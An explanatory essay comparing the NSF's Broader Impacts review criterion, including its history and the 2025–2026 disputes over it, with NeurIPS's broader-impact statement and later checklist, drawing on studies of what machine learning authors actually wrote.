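# The NSF Broader Impacts criterion and the NeurIPS broader-impact statement

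## What the NSF criterion asks and how it has been judged

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a federal agency that funds basic research and education across science and engineering. Since 1997 it has judged every grant proposal on two criteria, Intellectual Merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and Broader Impacts (the potential to benefit society). NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is a leading machine learning conference. In 2020 its organisers required every submitted paper to discuss its good and bad consequences for society, and a year later they replaced that requirement with a checklist. Both institutions made researchers write about society to get a grant or a place at the conference. The NSF has done so for nearly thirty years, so it is the natural place to look for evidence of what a conference could expect. How good a guide it is depends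 on what researchers have to write, who judges the answer, what happens to them if the answer is bad, and whether any research changes as a result.

### How a proposal becomes a grant

Merit review is the NSF's process for choosing among proposals. Under the agency's proposal guide, an applicant writes a one-page summary with a separate statement on each of the two criteria, and a longer project description with a section on Broader Impacts. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, the program directors who run the agency's funding programs (also called program officers) first check that the proposal is complete, and may return it without review if it is not. They then typically choose outside experts in the field, who read the proposal individually, as a panel, or both, and assess it on the two criteria. Some programs add other criteria.

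The experts only advise the program director, who recommends funding or refusal. The program director also considers such things as whether the agency's portfolio needs a different approach to the same question or whether a risky idea might transform a field. The program director's division or office normally gives the final approval on scientific grounds, according to the University of California's (2026) description of the current rules in a comment to the agency. A grants officer checks the finances and issues the award. According to NSF's *Merit Review*, an archived guide for applicants, most successful proposals do not receive "Excellent" from every reviewer. The program director therefore has considerable discretion, and the weight of Broader Impacts in any one decision depends heavily on that person's judgment.

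### Two criteria in place of four

The NSF started in 1951 with one criterion, scientific merit, which included the competence of the investigator. It moved to five criteria in 1967, eleven in 1974 and four in 1981. The 1981 criteria were the researcher's competence, the intrinsic merit of the research, its utility or relevance, and its effect on the infrastructure of science and engineering. So the NSF formally judged proposals on their usefulness long before it introduced the Broader Impacts criterion.

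When it announced the new system, the NSF (1997) cited its growing work in education and partnerships and a new strategic plan as reasons for the change. Another reason was that surveys of reviewers and staff had found that people did not always understand the four criteria or apply them uniformly. "The new criteria are clearer and easier to apply," said Joseph Bordogna, then the agency's acting deputy director.

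A task force of the NSF and the National Science Board, the agency's governing body, published draft merit review criteria in November 1996. *NSF Will Implement New Merit Review Criteria* (1997), from the American Institute of Physics's policy newsletter, records 325 public responses over two months. The task force acted on some of them by putting more emphasis on researchers' competence, clarifying the wording on diversity and on benefits to society, and rephrasing some questions so that reviewers would explain themselves instead of answering yes or no. The board approved the revised criteria on 28 March 1997 for all proposals reviewed from 1 October.

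Under Broader Impacts, the board suggested five questions for reviewers to consider:

- how well the activity advances discovery while also promoting teaching, training and learning;
- how well it broadens the participation of underrepresented groups (gender, ethnicity and geography were the examples);
- how far it will improve the infrastructure of research and education, such as facilities, instruments, networks and partnerships;
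- whether the results will reach a broad audience and so improve scientific and technological understanding;
- what benefits the activity may have for society.

Most of these five questions concern science's own students, instruments, workforce and audience. Only the last is about society at large, and it covers only benefits. Since none is about harm, a chemist whose new compound might also make a good poison could answer all five fully without mentioning that danger. The NSF has separate rules for particular hazards, such as those in research on human subjects, but they are not part of the criterion. A reviewer could still mark a proposal down for doing more harm than good, since that would bear on its benefit to society, but nothing in the wording prompts anyone to consider harm. In 2020, by contrast, NeurIPS asked for a discussion of bad consequences as well as good ones.

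### The dispute over the criterion

Within two years, the agency's director asked university presidents for more attention to Broader Impacts. In *Important Notice*, Colwell (1999) urged them to stress both criteria to proposal writers and reviewers, and promised that the NSF would tighten its own procedures. The letter would probably have been unnecessary if everyone had been following the rule. In 2002 the NSF began returning, without review, any proposal whose summary did not address both criteria separately, but this change did not penalize thin answers.

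Researchers' most basic complaint was that they could not tell what counted as a broader impact. Under the 1997 questions, both a possible future use of a theorem and a mathematician's summer school for teenagers could count. Colwell's notice described the questions as suggestions, not all of which would apply to any one proposal. There is a sensible case for that looseness, because no single definition could fit the work of both a bridge engineer and a number theorist. But it also meant that two reviewers could judge the same section by different standards. According to the essay *NSF and Public Accountability* (2011), scientists had grown more comfortable with the criterion by June 2011, "with some grumbling", but still disagreed about what counted and how to balance it against Intellectual Merit.

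The 1997 instructions told reviewers that the two criteria "need not be weighted equally". AIP reported that reviewers commented on each criterion separately but gave the proposal a single composite rating. That rating did not show whether a reviewer had considered both criteria or only the science. By 2011, the NSF's official position was that the criteria were equally important. In response to the board's latest review, the Association of Science and Technology Centers (ASTC), whose members are mostly science museums, argued that the NSF should treat the criteria as co-equal and score them separately.

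The criterion also burdens applicants. Each must devise a plan for Broader Impacts, and most of these plans go unused because most proposals are rejected. In 1997 the NSF received nearly 30,000 proposals and funded about a third of them. Designing a museum exhibit or a teacher-training course also takes skills that a physics laboratory may not have. Universities have responded by hiring help. The proposal office at the University of California, Davis, for example, advises applicants on their plans and points them to an online toolkit and consultants' webinars, according to UC Davis' *NSF Update*. This help reduces the work for individual researchers, but it also means that a well-written section may reflect the university's support staff more than the researcher's own thinking.

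The deepest objection is that the NSF picks reviewers for their knowledge of a scientific field, which doesn't qualify them to predict the field's effects on society. Barry Bozeman and Craig Boardman, who study science policy, made this objection in *Broad Impacts and Narrow Perspectives* (2009). They described the criterion as passing the buck because it gives scientists a responsibility for social outcomes that belongs to policymakers. The NSF's own guidance does little to meet the objection. According to *Chapter III*, the part of the NSF's proposal guide that covers review, reviewers judging broader impacts should ideally have "broader or more generalized knowledge" of the relevant subfields of science and engineering. But broad scientific knowledge gives a chemist no particular authority on labour markets or schools. Colwell's notice let reviewers address only the questions they felt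 qualified to judge, which is honest but leaves open who judges the rest.

J. Britt Holbrook and Robert Frodeman, philosophers who have written about the criterion for many years, defended the use of peer review for this purpose in *Peer Review and the Ex Ante Assessment of Societal Impacts* (2011). A defender can point out that reviewers also guess about scientific importance, and nobody abolishes Intellectual Merit for that reason. A defender can also say that a "peer" need not be a fellow specialist, so the agency could put teachers or engineers from industry on its panels. And scientists do know something about much of what the criterion covers, such as training students or sharing data. These replies seem strong for the first four of the 1997 questions but are weaker for the fifth, on benefits to society at large, where Bozeman and Boardman's objection is strongest.

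### What Congress and the board changed

The National Science Board set up a task force to re-examine both criteria in February 2010. Before the task force finished, the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 required the NSF to keep a Broader Impacts criterion and listed seven goals for it: economic competitiveness, public health and welfare, national defence, partnerships between universities and industry, a globally competitive technical workforce, public scientific literacy, and wider participation in science by women and underrepresented groups. These are all benefits again, but the 1997 list had mostly concerned the scientific enterprise, while this one reads like a list of reasons for a government to fund science at all. Federal law now requires the NSF to keep both Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts as the basis for evaluating proposals, as the University of California pointed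 out.

The board published a draft revision in mid-2011, took comments, and settled on a final text that December. The NSF kept both criteria and tried to define them more precisely. It defined Broader Impacts as the potential to benefit society and contribute to "specific, desired societal outcomes". An applicant could meet this criterion through the research itself, through activities directly related to it, or through complementary activities that the project supports. The mathematician's theorem and summer school therefore both count.

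The board also gave reviewers the same five considerations for both criteria: the activity's potential, its originality, the soundness of the plan (including a way to assess success), the qualifications of the people, and their resources. On paper, this made the requirements stricter. A proposal to visit schools, for example, now needed a rationale, someone qualified to do it, and a way to tell whether it had worked.

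In the same text, however, the board included among its new principles that NSF projects should serve societal goals "in the aggregate", and that assessing a small activity in isolation is unlikely to be meaningful. This is a fair answer to the complaint about burden, since nobody should expect one modest grant to improve national science literacy. But reviewers still have to judge one proposal at a time. If the effects only become visible across hundreds of projects, it is hard to see how a reviewer can rank two plans by their effects, and the board did not solve that problem. The revised criteria took effect in January 2013.

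### The board's review of 2025

The board's next look at merit review took three years. It surveyed staff, held focus groups and listening sessions, and asked the public for comments, according to *National Science Board Convenes* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of societies in the behavioural and brain sciences. The call for comments, in the Federal Register (2024), invited feedback on all parts of the policy "and particularly on the Broader Impacts Criterion". The board released its report, *Merit Review for a Changing Landscape*, on 17 December 2025.

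The report's most useful evidence is a survey of the NSF's own staff. In its summary the National Science Board gives these figures:

| Question to NSF staff | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How do you weigh the criteria? | More weight on Intellectual Merit | 61% |
| | Both equally | 34% |
| | More weight on Broader Impacts | 5% |
| Is it clear how to assess the criterion? | Yes, for Intellectual Merit | 96% |
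| | Yes, for Broader Impacts | 53% |

The National Science Board's briefing slides, *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), give sample sizes of 204 and 232, apparently for weighting and clarity respectively. The samples are modest, and they record what staff believe about their own practice, which may differ from what they do. The survey also did not cover outside reviewers. Still, these staff work with the criteria for a living. If barely half of them find Broader Impacts clear to assess, a reviewer who reads a few proposals a year is unlikely to find it clearer. The NSF introduced the 1997 criteria partly because staff and reviewers found the old ones confusing. After 28 years and one thorough rewrite, Broader Impacts was still confusing, though Intellectual Merit no longer was.

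The board concluded that both criteria were nonetheless "appropriate and sufficient" and that the problem was how people interpreted and applied them. It recommended sharper definitions and a wider pool of reviewers, drawn from more regions, more kinds of institution and more of industry. The NSF (2025) added venture capital to that list in its announcement. This partly answers the objection about competence, although venture capitalists know about markets, and market effects are only one kind of social effect.

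The first recommendation on the list was to "pursue renaming" Broader Impacts as "Societal Benefits". The new name would fit the content better, because impacts can be good or bad, and someone who knows only the present name could easily think the NSF asks about both.

### How things stand in December 2026

The criterion has not been renamed, as far as the public record shows. The National Science Board was still presenting the change as a recommendation in April 2026, and the NSF's account of its funding decisions still used "broader impacts" in July. The name also appears in the law, which may be why the board chose the cautious verb "pursue".

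The criterion's requirements have changed more than its name. On 18 April 2025 the NSF issued a statement of priorities that narrowed the goal of broadening participation. The University of Minnesota's *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities* (2025) reports that the statement kept both review criteria. According to the passages that the New Jersey university NJIT sent to its staff, work under the Broader Impacts criterion must now aim to create opportunities "for all Americans everywhere" and must not favour some groups over others. Any outreach or recruitment has to be open to everyone. UC Davis advised building such plans around income, geography, type of institution or career stage. A summer physics programme for girls had been a standard way to meet the seventh of Congress's goals. After April 2025 such a programme went against the agency's priorities if it excluded boys,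 though Congress had not changed the goal.

The NSF applied the new priorities to grants it had already made. The American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reports that the NSF had terminated more than 1,700 grants by late May 2025, some 800 of them from its directorate for science education. The total includes nearly 200 grants to Harvard University, terminated as part of a wider action against the university, so it does not measure how many projects ended because of their Broader Impacts plans.

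NSF has also scaled back its review process. Under rules in force since 15 December 2025, two days before the board's report came out, a proposal needs two outside reviews instead of three, and panels are optional. COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, from an association that lobbies for the social sciences, notes that the rules conflict with the board's report. The board wanted reviewers to go into more detail, especially on Broader Impacts, but the rules cap the panel's summary for a rejected applicant at three to five sentences, so applicants will learn less about why their plans fell short.

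In September 2026 Stone, the official then running the NSF, promised in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026) to fund curiosity-driven research "without regard to practical application or ancillary objectives", and to fund a separate portfolio of programs for training the scientific workforce. This direction is in tension with the Broader Impacts criterion, which the NSF is still legally required to evaluate. Many applicants have offered training and outreach as their broader impacts, and an agency that pays for these elsewhere has less reason to reward them in an ordinary research grant.

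In 2026 the dispute was over who decides which grants are funded. In May the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed rules for all federal grants that would give political appointees the power to approve awards and let agencies cancel active grants when priorities change (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). The NSF wrote parts of that plan into a draft replacement for its proposal guide. The draft kept the merit-review principles but sent each funding recommendation through more senior staff, and FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026) warned of a political checkpoint that could overrule expert review.

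*NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reports that the NSF removed the provisions tied to the White House plan after receiving more than 3,200 comments. The decision does not change the wording of the Broader Impacts criterion, since the withdrawn provisions that Knott describes concerned cancelling grants and paying for publication. It matters indirectly, because the criterion is so loosely defined that its meaning depends on who applies it, and an appointee with a veto could take "benefit to society" to mean the administration's programme. This could still happen. The University of California traced one of the disputed steps, approval by an undefined "NSF leadership official", to the NSF's own draft rather than the White House plan, so the agency's retreat, recorded in its documents of late October, does not by itself remove that step. Congress has barred the budget office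 from advancing its rule only until 11 December 2026, and the NSF intends to reconsider the matter once that rule is final.

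## The NeurIPS requirement, its replacement by a checklist, and the comparison with the NSF

The idea behind the NeurIPS requirement was published two years before the conference adopted it. In a 2018 blog post, a group of computer scientists from the Future of Computing Academy, then a new body within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), complained that their field advertised the benefits of its research and ignored the harms. The post, archived as *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), asked peer reviewers to insist that papers and proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Since authors already wrote plenty about benefits, in practice this meant making them write about harms.

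### The 2018 proposal and its debt to the NSF

Hecht and colleagues suggested a section near the end of each paper, called "Broader Impacts" or "Societal Impacts", with citations supporting its claims. They wanted reviewers to start with a generous reading of "reasonable", under which authors should address any harm relevant to the paper that the press had widely covered. A proposal for robots that care for old people at home, for example, would have to discuss the million or more Americans who do that work for a living.

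They expected researchers to object that nobody can predict how a technology will be used. They replied that researchers make such predictions all the time when they describe benefits, and that some harms, such as the threat of driverless cars to drivers' jobs, were obvious years ahead. This reply is persuasive when an author's introduction promises better healthcare, but less so when a theorist promises no practical benefits.

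Hecht and colleagues treated grants and papers differently. They wanted reviewers to be very critical of a proposal that would probably do more harm than good, because taxpayers would be funding work that harmed them. They thought a conference should still publish a paper whose harms probably outweighed its benefits, provided it described those harms honestly, but that universities should hold it against researchers if they kept choosing such projects. They wanted reviewers to reject papers that misdescribed their impacts, such as a paper on predicting illness from social media data that never mentions privacy.

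They listed NSF proposals among the places where computer scientists view their work too optimistically. They also pointed out that the NSF already required a Broader Impacts section. They thought this section covered only the benefits of research, and that NSF reviewers could simply start insisting on harms as well.

There is much less evidence that the conference's organisers drew on the NSF. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) doesn't mention the agency. The FAQ for authors from NeurIPS (2020) refers them to Hecht and colleagues, a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI and a sample paper, but not to the NSF. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) lists what inspired the revision. Its sources include ACM guidance on reporting negative impacts, an earlier checklist on reproducibility and another conference's ethics questions, but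 not the NSF. The organisers may well have known the criterion, since many American computer scientists apply for NSF grants. But these documents support only an indirect influence, through Hecht and colleagues, and none of them shows that anyone at NeurIPS studied how the criterion had worked.

Later writers made the explicit comparison with the NSF. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) used the NSF and other funders as precedents from which NeurIPS could learn. The analogy may be a good one, but it isn't evidence of where the NeurIPS requirement came from.

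### The procedure in 2020

The 2020 call required every author to include a statement on the work's "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", discussing both good and bad outcomes. The statement did not count toward the paper's eight-page limit, so it took no space from experiments or proofs. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, the conference's communications chair, Michael Littman, said the statements would appear with the published papers.

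The FAQ also let authors write that a discussion of broader impacts was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, or general enough that they foresaw no particular application. It supplied the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence" for them to use. The exemption for general work is the more generous of the two, because it covers methods that people could use for nearly any application, such as a faster way to train neural networks.

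*The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (Hullman, 2020) quotes the program chairs' report that they rejected no submission for lacking the statement, though they required one in the final version of accepted papers.

Ordinary machine learning researchers reviewed each paper under an area chair, who oversaw the reviews and recommended a decision. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) set out two questions for the reviewers. The first was whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work (yes, no or partially). The second was whether the submission raised ethical concerns, such as data that reinforced unfair bias or a primary purpose of injury. If a reviewer flagged a concern and the area chair shared it, the paper could go to ethics review by people who knew both ethics and machine learning. Reviewers were supposed to score a paper without regard to whether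 they had flagged it.

NeurIPS authors had little to gain from writing a good broader-impact statement. The call listed "potential impact" among the criteria for acceptance, but under the guidelines, a paper's significance depended on how much researchers or practitioners would use its ideas. At the NSF, by contrast, a strong Broader Impacts plan can help win the grant.

### Whether a paper could fail on ethical grounds

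The 2020 NeurIPS rules look contradictory about when a submission could be rejected. The call for papers allowed the conference to reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". But according to the FAQ, a submission could not be rejected solely because of its broader-impact section.

The call for papers concerns the research itself, with methods, applications and data as its examples, while the FAQ concerns only the broader-impact statement. A careless statement alone was therefore not grounds for rejection, but a paper on a system whose main purpose was to injure people could be rejected however well its statement was written. The two questions on the review form reflect the same distinction. The program chairs rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year.

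The NeurIPS policy was nearly the reverse of what Hecht and colleagues had proposed. They would have published harmful research if the paper described its impacts honestly, and rejected papers that described them misleadingly. NeurIPS could reject research for being harmful, but would not reject a paper for its statement alone. It adopted their proposed section and their insistence on covering harms, but not the penalty meant to make authors take the section seriously.

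Hullman, a computer scientist who does not publish at NeurIPS, noticed that a frank statement might alert a reviewer to a danger the reviewer would otherwise have missed. The reviewer could then flag the paper, and the chairs could reject it for the danger. The statement would not formally be the reason for the rejection, but the authors would have been better off not mentioning the danger. It's hard to see how the organisers could have removed this problem without giving up either the statement or the power to reject papers for such dangers.

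### The checklist of 2021

NeurIPS required the separate statement for one year. After reading authors' survey responses and listening to a workshop about the statements, the 2021 program chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. They also hoped authors would think about these matters earlier, so they built a checklist into the paper template. It covered reproducibility, limitations and research ethics as well as effects on society. In its account of the new ethics guidelines, NeurIPS (2021) said the chairs had "consolidated the effort started in 2020".

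However, the chairs now asked for less about societal impact. The NeurIPS checklist asked, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors answered yes, no or n/a, and could add a reason. Unlike the NSF's criterion, which concerned only benefits, this question concerned only harms. Dropping benefits made some sense, since authors seldom need prompting to mention them.

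The discussion of societal impacts also now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. They encouraged authors to use the extra page for this discussion first, but authors could instead add another experiment, which might raise a reviewer's score. Accepted papers did not have to include the checklist when published, so a "no" answer could stay out of the public record. The chairs told reviewers to accept some "no" answers and to reward candour about harms.

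Ethics review continued separately. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji et al., 2021) reports that the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them flagged papers regardless of technical merit. In 2020, only flagged papers with strong technical reviews had been sent to ethics reviewers. Ethics reviewers gave advice, but only the program chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds.

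The weak point of the ethics review was its reliance on reviewers to flag papers. As part of a wider experiment, the organisers gave 882 papers to two independent sets of reviewers. One set flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Random flagging would have produced less than one match on average, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. Still, a paper's chance of an ethics review depended largely on who reviewed it. Late in the process the chairs resorted to keyword searches, which found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices.

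### The rule in 2026

Later chairs kept the checklist but changed the question. According to Hullman's 2024 blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, by 2023 the question began with "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". The current version covers benefits again, asking whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts.

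NeurIPS does not require authors to write a section called "broader impacts", according to both its FAQ (NeurIPS, 2025) and its current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors should still consider possible negative impacts, and may discuss them anywhere in the paper within the nine-page limit. This part of the handbook mentions only negative impacts, so it doesn't quite match the checklist.

Under the NeurIPS (2026) template, authors answer each question "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and must now justify the answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if its authors delete the checklist, and publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper. Answering "No" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection, though reviewers use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. For some questions, including whether the abstract's claims match the results, the guidelines warn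 that a "No" "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". The question on broader impacts has no such warning.

That question does come with better guidance than authors had in 2020. Authors should consider harm from a system that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse. They should mention a harmful application if their work leads directly to it. This keeps the 2020 exemption for general work but defines it more precisely. For example, an author who improves the quality of generated images should mention deepfakes (convincing fake pictures or videos of real people), but one who improves a general method for training neural networks need not, even though it would help someone build a deepfake generator faster.

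An answer to the broader-impacts question can be as short as "N/A". Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) gave that answer for *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, which compares methods for predicting the time until an event such as a patient's death. They explained that their analysis had "no obvious or inherent / direct links to potential harms". Even if that is right about harms, the question also covers benefits, and the paper warns that common tests can make badly calibrated models look reliable. That warning would matter to anyone using such a model in a hospital.

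The handbook also contains a Code of Ethics, and reviewers flag papers that may violate it. For example, NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. As in 2021, ethics reviewers give advice, and the program chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases.

### ICML's default sentence

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) introduced a separate broader-impact statement after NeurIPS had dropped its own. Hullman reported in 2024 that ICML used nearly the same words as the 2020 NeurIPS call to ask for a statement at the end of each paper, outside the page limit. It also gave authors with little to say a standard text acknowledging "many potential societal consequences" of the work, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warned authors to consider whether they had more to say, because the statement would be visible if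 someone later flagged the paper for ethics review.

The 2020 opt-out at NeurIPS was at least a claim about the paper, and a reviewer could say it was false. ICML's sentence is true of almost any paper, so an author can paste it in without deciding anything. This makes the requirement very easy to meet and nearly useless to a reader.

ICML still has the impact statement. Its 2026 rules, *Research Ethics*, require authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material to address this "in the impact statement". Authors should also thoughtfully discuss risks directly associated with their work, but they need not fully cover speculative uses of general-purpose methods. The rules neither repeat nor withdraw the default sentence.

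### How the NSF and NeurIPS compare

Prunkl and colleagues compared the NeurIPS requirement with the requirements of research funders, the ethics rules of some ACM conferences, and the reviews done by institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. They found that NeurIPS and the funders both considered later uses of the research as well as how it was done, and covered nearly every kind of research. But funders asked mainly about benefits, before the work began, while NeurIPS asked about both benefits and harms, after it was finished. Review boards consider harm early, but only harm to the people being studied.

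The table adds who judges and what is at stake, and brings the comparison up to 2026.

| | NSF | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of research | Before it starts | After it is done | After it is done |
| What authors write | A plan for Broader Impacts | A separate statement or an opt-out | A checklist answer with a short reason |
| Benefits or harms | Benefits | Both | Both, though the handbook mentions only harms |
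| Who judges | Outside experts advise, program director recommends | Reviewers and area chairs; ethics reviewers advise on flagged papers; program chairs can reject | As in 2020 |
| What is at stake | A grant, and the plan counts towards it | Publication, but not because of the statement alone | Publication; leaving out the checklist is fatal, answering "No" normally isn't |

The NSF's earlier timing is an advantage, because a research plan is easier to change than a finished project, but researchers may not use that opportunity to think about harm. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which a funder asked nanoscience applicants to list environmental, health and societal risks as well as ethical concerns. Very few applicants mentioned the environment and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later told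 interviewers that they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This was one experiment in one field, but it suggests that adding "and harms" to the NSF's criterion would not achieve much without help from such specialists.

The NSF and NeurIPS also mean different things by "impact". An NSF applicant can satisfy the criterion with outreach that has little to do with the effects of the research, while NeurIPS is concerned with what the research itself might do. Suppose, for example, that a university team wants to recognise faces in blurred footage from street cameras.

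The team applies to the NSF before it has developed a method. In its Broader Impacts section, it says the work will help find missing people and promises a summer course in computer vision, open to every student in the district. Reviewers ask whether the course has a sound plan and a qualified teacher. The criterion doesn't prompt them to ask about police identifying people at a protest. If a reviewer does raise this, the objection could lead the NSF to reject the proposal, or persuade the team to change the project before it collects any images of faces.

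Suppose the team had finished the work in time for NeurIPS 2020. It would have had to write about the protest as well as the missing people, and could not plausibly have claimed to foresee no application. If it had written two vague lines, a reviewer could have marked the statement inadequate, but the chairs would not have rejected the paper for that alone. If the method failed more often on dark-skinned faces, a reviewer could have flagged the paper for unfair bias, and an ethics review might have led to rejection.

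In 2026 the team can answer "Yes" on the checklist and point to a paragraph on surveillance, which must fit within the nine-page limit. It can also answer "No" with a reason, probably without penalty. A separate question covers the safeguards it has put in place if it releases a model with a high risk of misuse. Under the Code of Ethics, researchers should consult local law before they collect bulk surveillance data, and may not use surveillance to predict race or sexuality. A reviewer who suspects a violation can flag the paper, but by then the team has already collected the footage and built the method.

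## What researchers write in response

Few NeurIPS authors used the opt-out that the 2020 rules allowed for theoretical or very general work. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and classed 185, about 10%, as opt-outs.

### The statements of 2020

Ashurst and colleagues got that figure by treating every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and reading the 361 shorter ones themselves. They found 74 hard to classify and counted 45 of those as opt-outs. Counting all 74 would have given an opt-out rate of 11%, and counting none would have given 7%, so the doubtful cases make little difference. The 60-word rule probably matters more. An author could write 100 words about how a method would help other researchers, never mention society, and still count among the 90% who made an attempt.

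Authors opted out mostly in the fields the opt-out was meant for. They did so in 25% of theory papers and 24% of papers on optimisation (the mathematics of finding the best solution to a problem), but in 2% of applications papers and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Three-quarters of theory papers still included a statement that their authors could probably have skipped.

NeurIPS broader-impact statements were usually one paragraph, with a median length of 138 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest ran to 4,337 words. Both satisfied the same rule. The longest appeared in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", which introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model and forerunner of ChatGPT. It discusses misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and the team included people whose main contribution to the paper was that analysis. The statement shows what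 a well-staffed company could do if it chose to, but it is far from typical. It alone raises the mean for language-processing papers from 223 words to 340. Papers on computer vision, the field that includes face recognition, averaged 166 words, slightly below the mean for the whole conference.

Length is a poor guide to whether a statement discusses harms, so Ashurst and colleagues also counted words. They took synonyms of "positive" and "negative" from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and left out negated uses. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". They called this a "crude proxy". It misses benefits and harms described without any of these words, such as a method's possible use in hospitals or by police to follow protesters. The count therefore suggests that statements leaned towards benefits but can't show by how much.

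Reading the statements gives firmer evidence. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of them in random order and grouped passages by theme until further statements added little. They found some statements that gave only benefits, and others in which a list of benefits ended in a brief caveat. One paper on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward) closed by remarking that any such method might be put to military use and that its own was "no exception". Unfortunately they did not count the one-sided statements, so it's unclear whether these were a small minority or a large one. They did count the types of impact that authors mentioned:

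| Type of impact | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Generalisability | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Labour | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 6% |

Much of what researchers write is about machine learning itself. Some authors connected a more efficient method to lower costs or energy use, but others treated efficiency as good in itself and did not discuss its effects on society. "Bias" sometimes meant discrimination and sometimes a statistical error, and Nanayakkara and colleagues could not always tell which. Only 6% of statements mentioned effects on work, a low share for a field that does so much to automate it. One researcher coded the statements and discussed the themes with her co-authors, so another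 reader might get somewhat different percentages.

### What remained when the section became optional

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, measured how many papers still discussed societal impact under the 2021 checklist. They searched that year's accepted papers and their PDF appendices for five phrases, such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. Discussions in the main text had a median length of 113 words.

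The engagement figures of 90% for 2020 and 33% for 2021 measure different things. In 2020 every accepted paper had to include the section, and the 90% is the share left after Ashurst and colleagues removed opt-outs. The 2021 figure includes papers that mentioned societal impact only to deny having any. In the sample that Liu and colleagues read closely, about 8% of statements said that theoretical work had no societal impact. Many of those would probably have counted as opt-outs a year earlier, so the 2021 figure is too high for a direct comparison.

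The phrase search could also make the estimate too low, because an author can describe surveillance without writing "societal impact". Liu and colleagues checked a dozen of the 1,566 papers the search had passed over and found no discussion it had missed. But by the usual statistical standard, a sample that small is compatible with as many as 22% of those papers containing one. Even at 22%, fewer than half of the 2021 papers would have discussed their impact.

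The fall was large, whatever its exact size, since at least half of accepted papers had no discussion of broader impacts once NeurIPS stopped requiring the section. The page limit, which now covered the discussion, may have contributed, but research on AI music papers suggests that authors skip an optional statement even when they get extra space for it. In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) looked at ISMIR, a music information retrieval conference that offered authors an optional extra page for ethics in 2024. Only 37 of 133 papers (28%) used it.

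They also looked at NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces that requires an ethics statement, and found one in 49 of 50 papers involving AI. But the organisers' instructions covered topics such as funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and many authors followed that wording closely and wrote about little else. So authors reliably include a statement when it is required, but they tend to write what they think the organisers want to see.

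Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements from 2021 in detail. Although the checklist question was only about harms, 36% of the statements discussed benefits, usually alongside harms. Malicious users appeared in 14% of the statements, often making deepfakes or spying on people.

Authors tended to place the problem outside their own work by blaming biased data that someone else might supply, asking practitioners to take "care", or saying that their whole subfield shared the problem. One team wrote that clustering methods (which sort data into groups) have general issues with fairness and privacy and that its own work should add no new ones, which may well be true but gives readers almost no information about the paper.

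Only 11% of the statements proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2.2%, or five papers, carried one out. In one of the five, the authors developed an approximation that needed much less computation because they were concerned about the environmental impact of training large models. Some of these omissions are understandable, since some theoretical papers have no obvious harm to mitigate and a single research team can do little about deepfakes in general. Still, the conference had asked authors in its guidelines to discuss mitigation when they identified a harm, and few did.

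### What ethics reviewers asked for

Liu and colleagues also read 96 ethics reviews, covering 50 papers from 2021. About 70% of the reviews raised issues such as discrimination, privacy or the use of disputed datasets. Another 22% were about compliance, such as papers that didn't document approval for research on human subjects or didn't discuss negative impacts.

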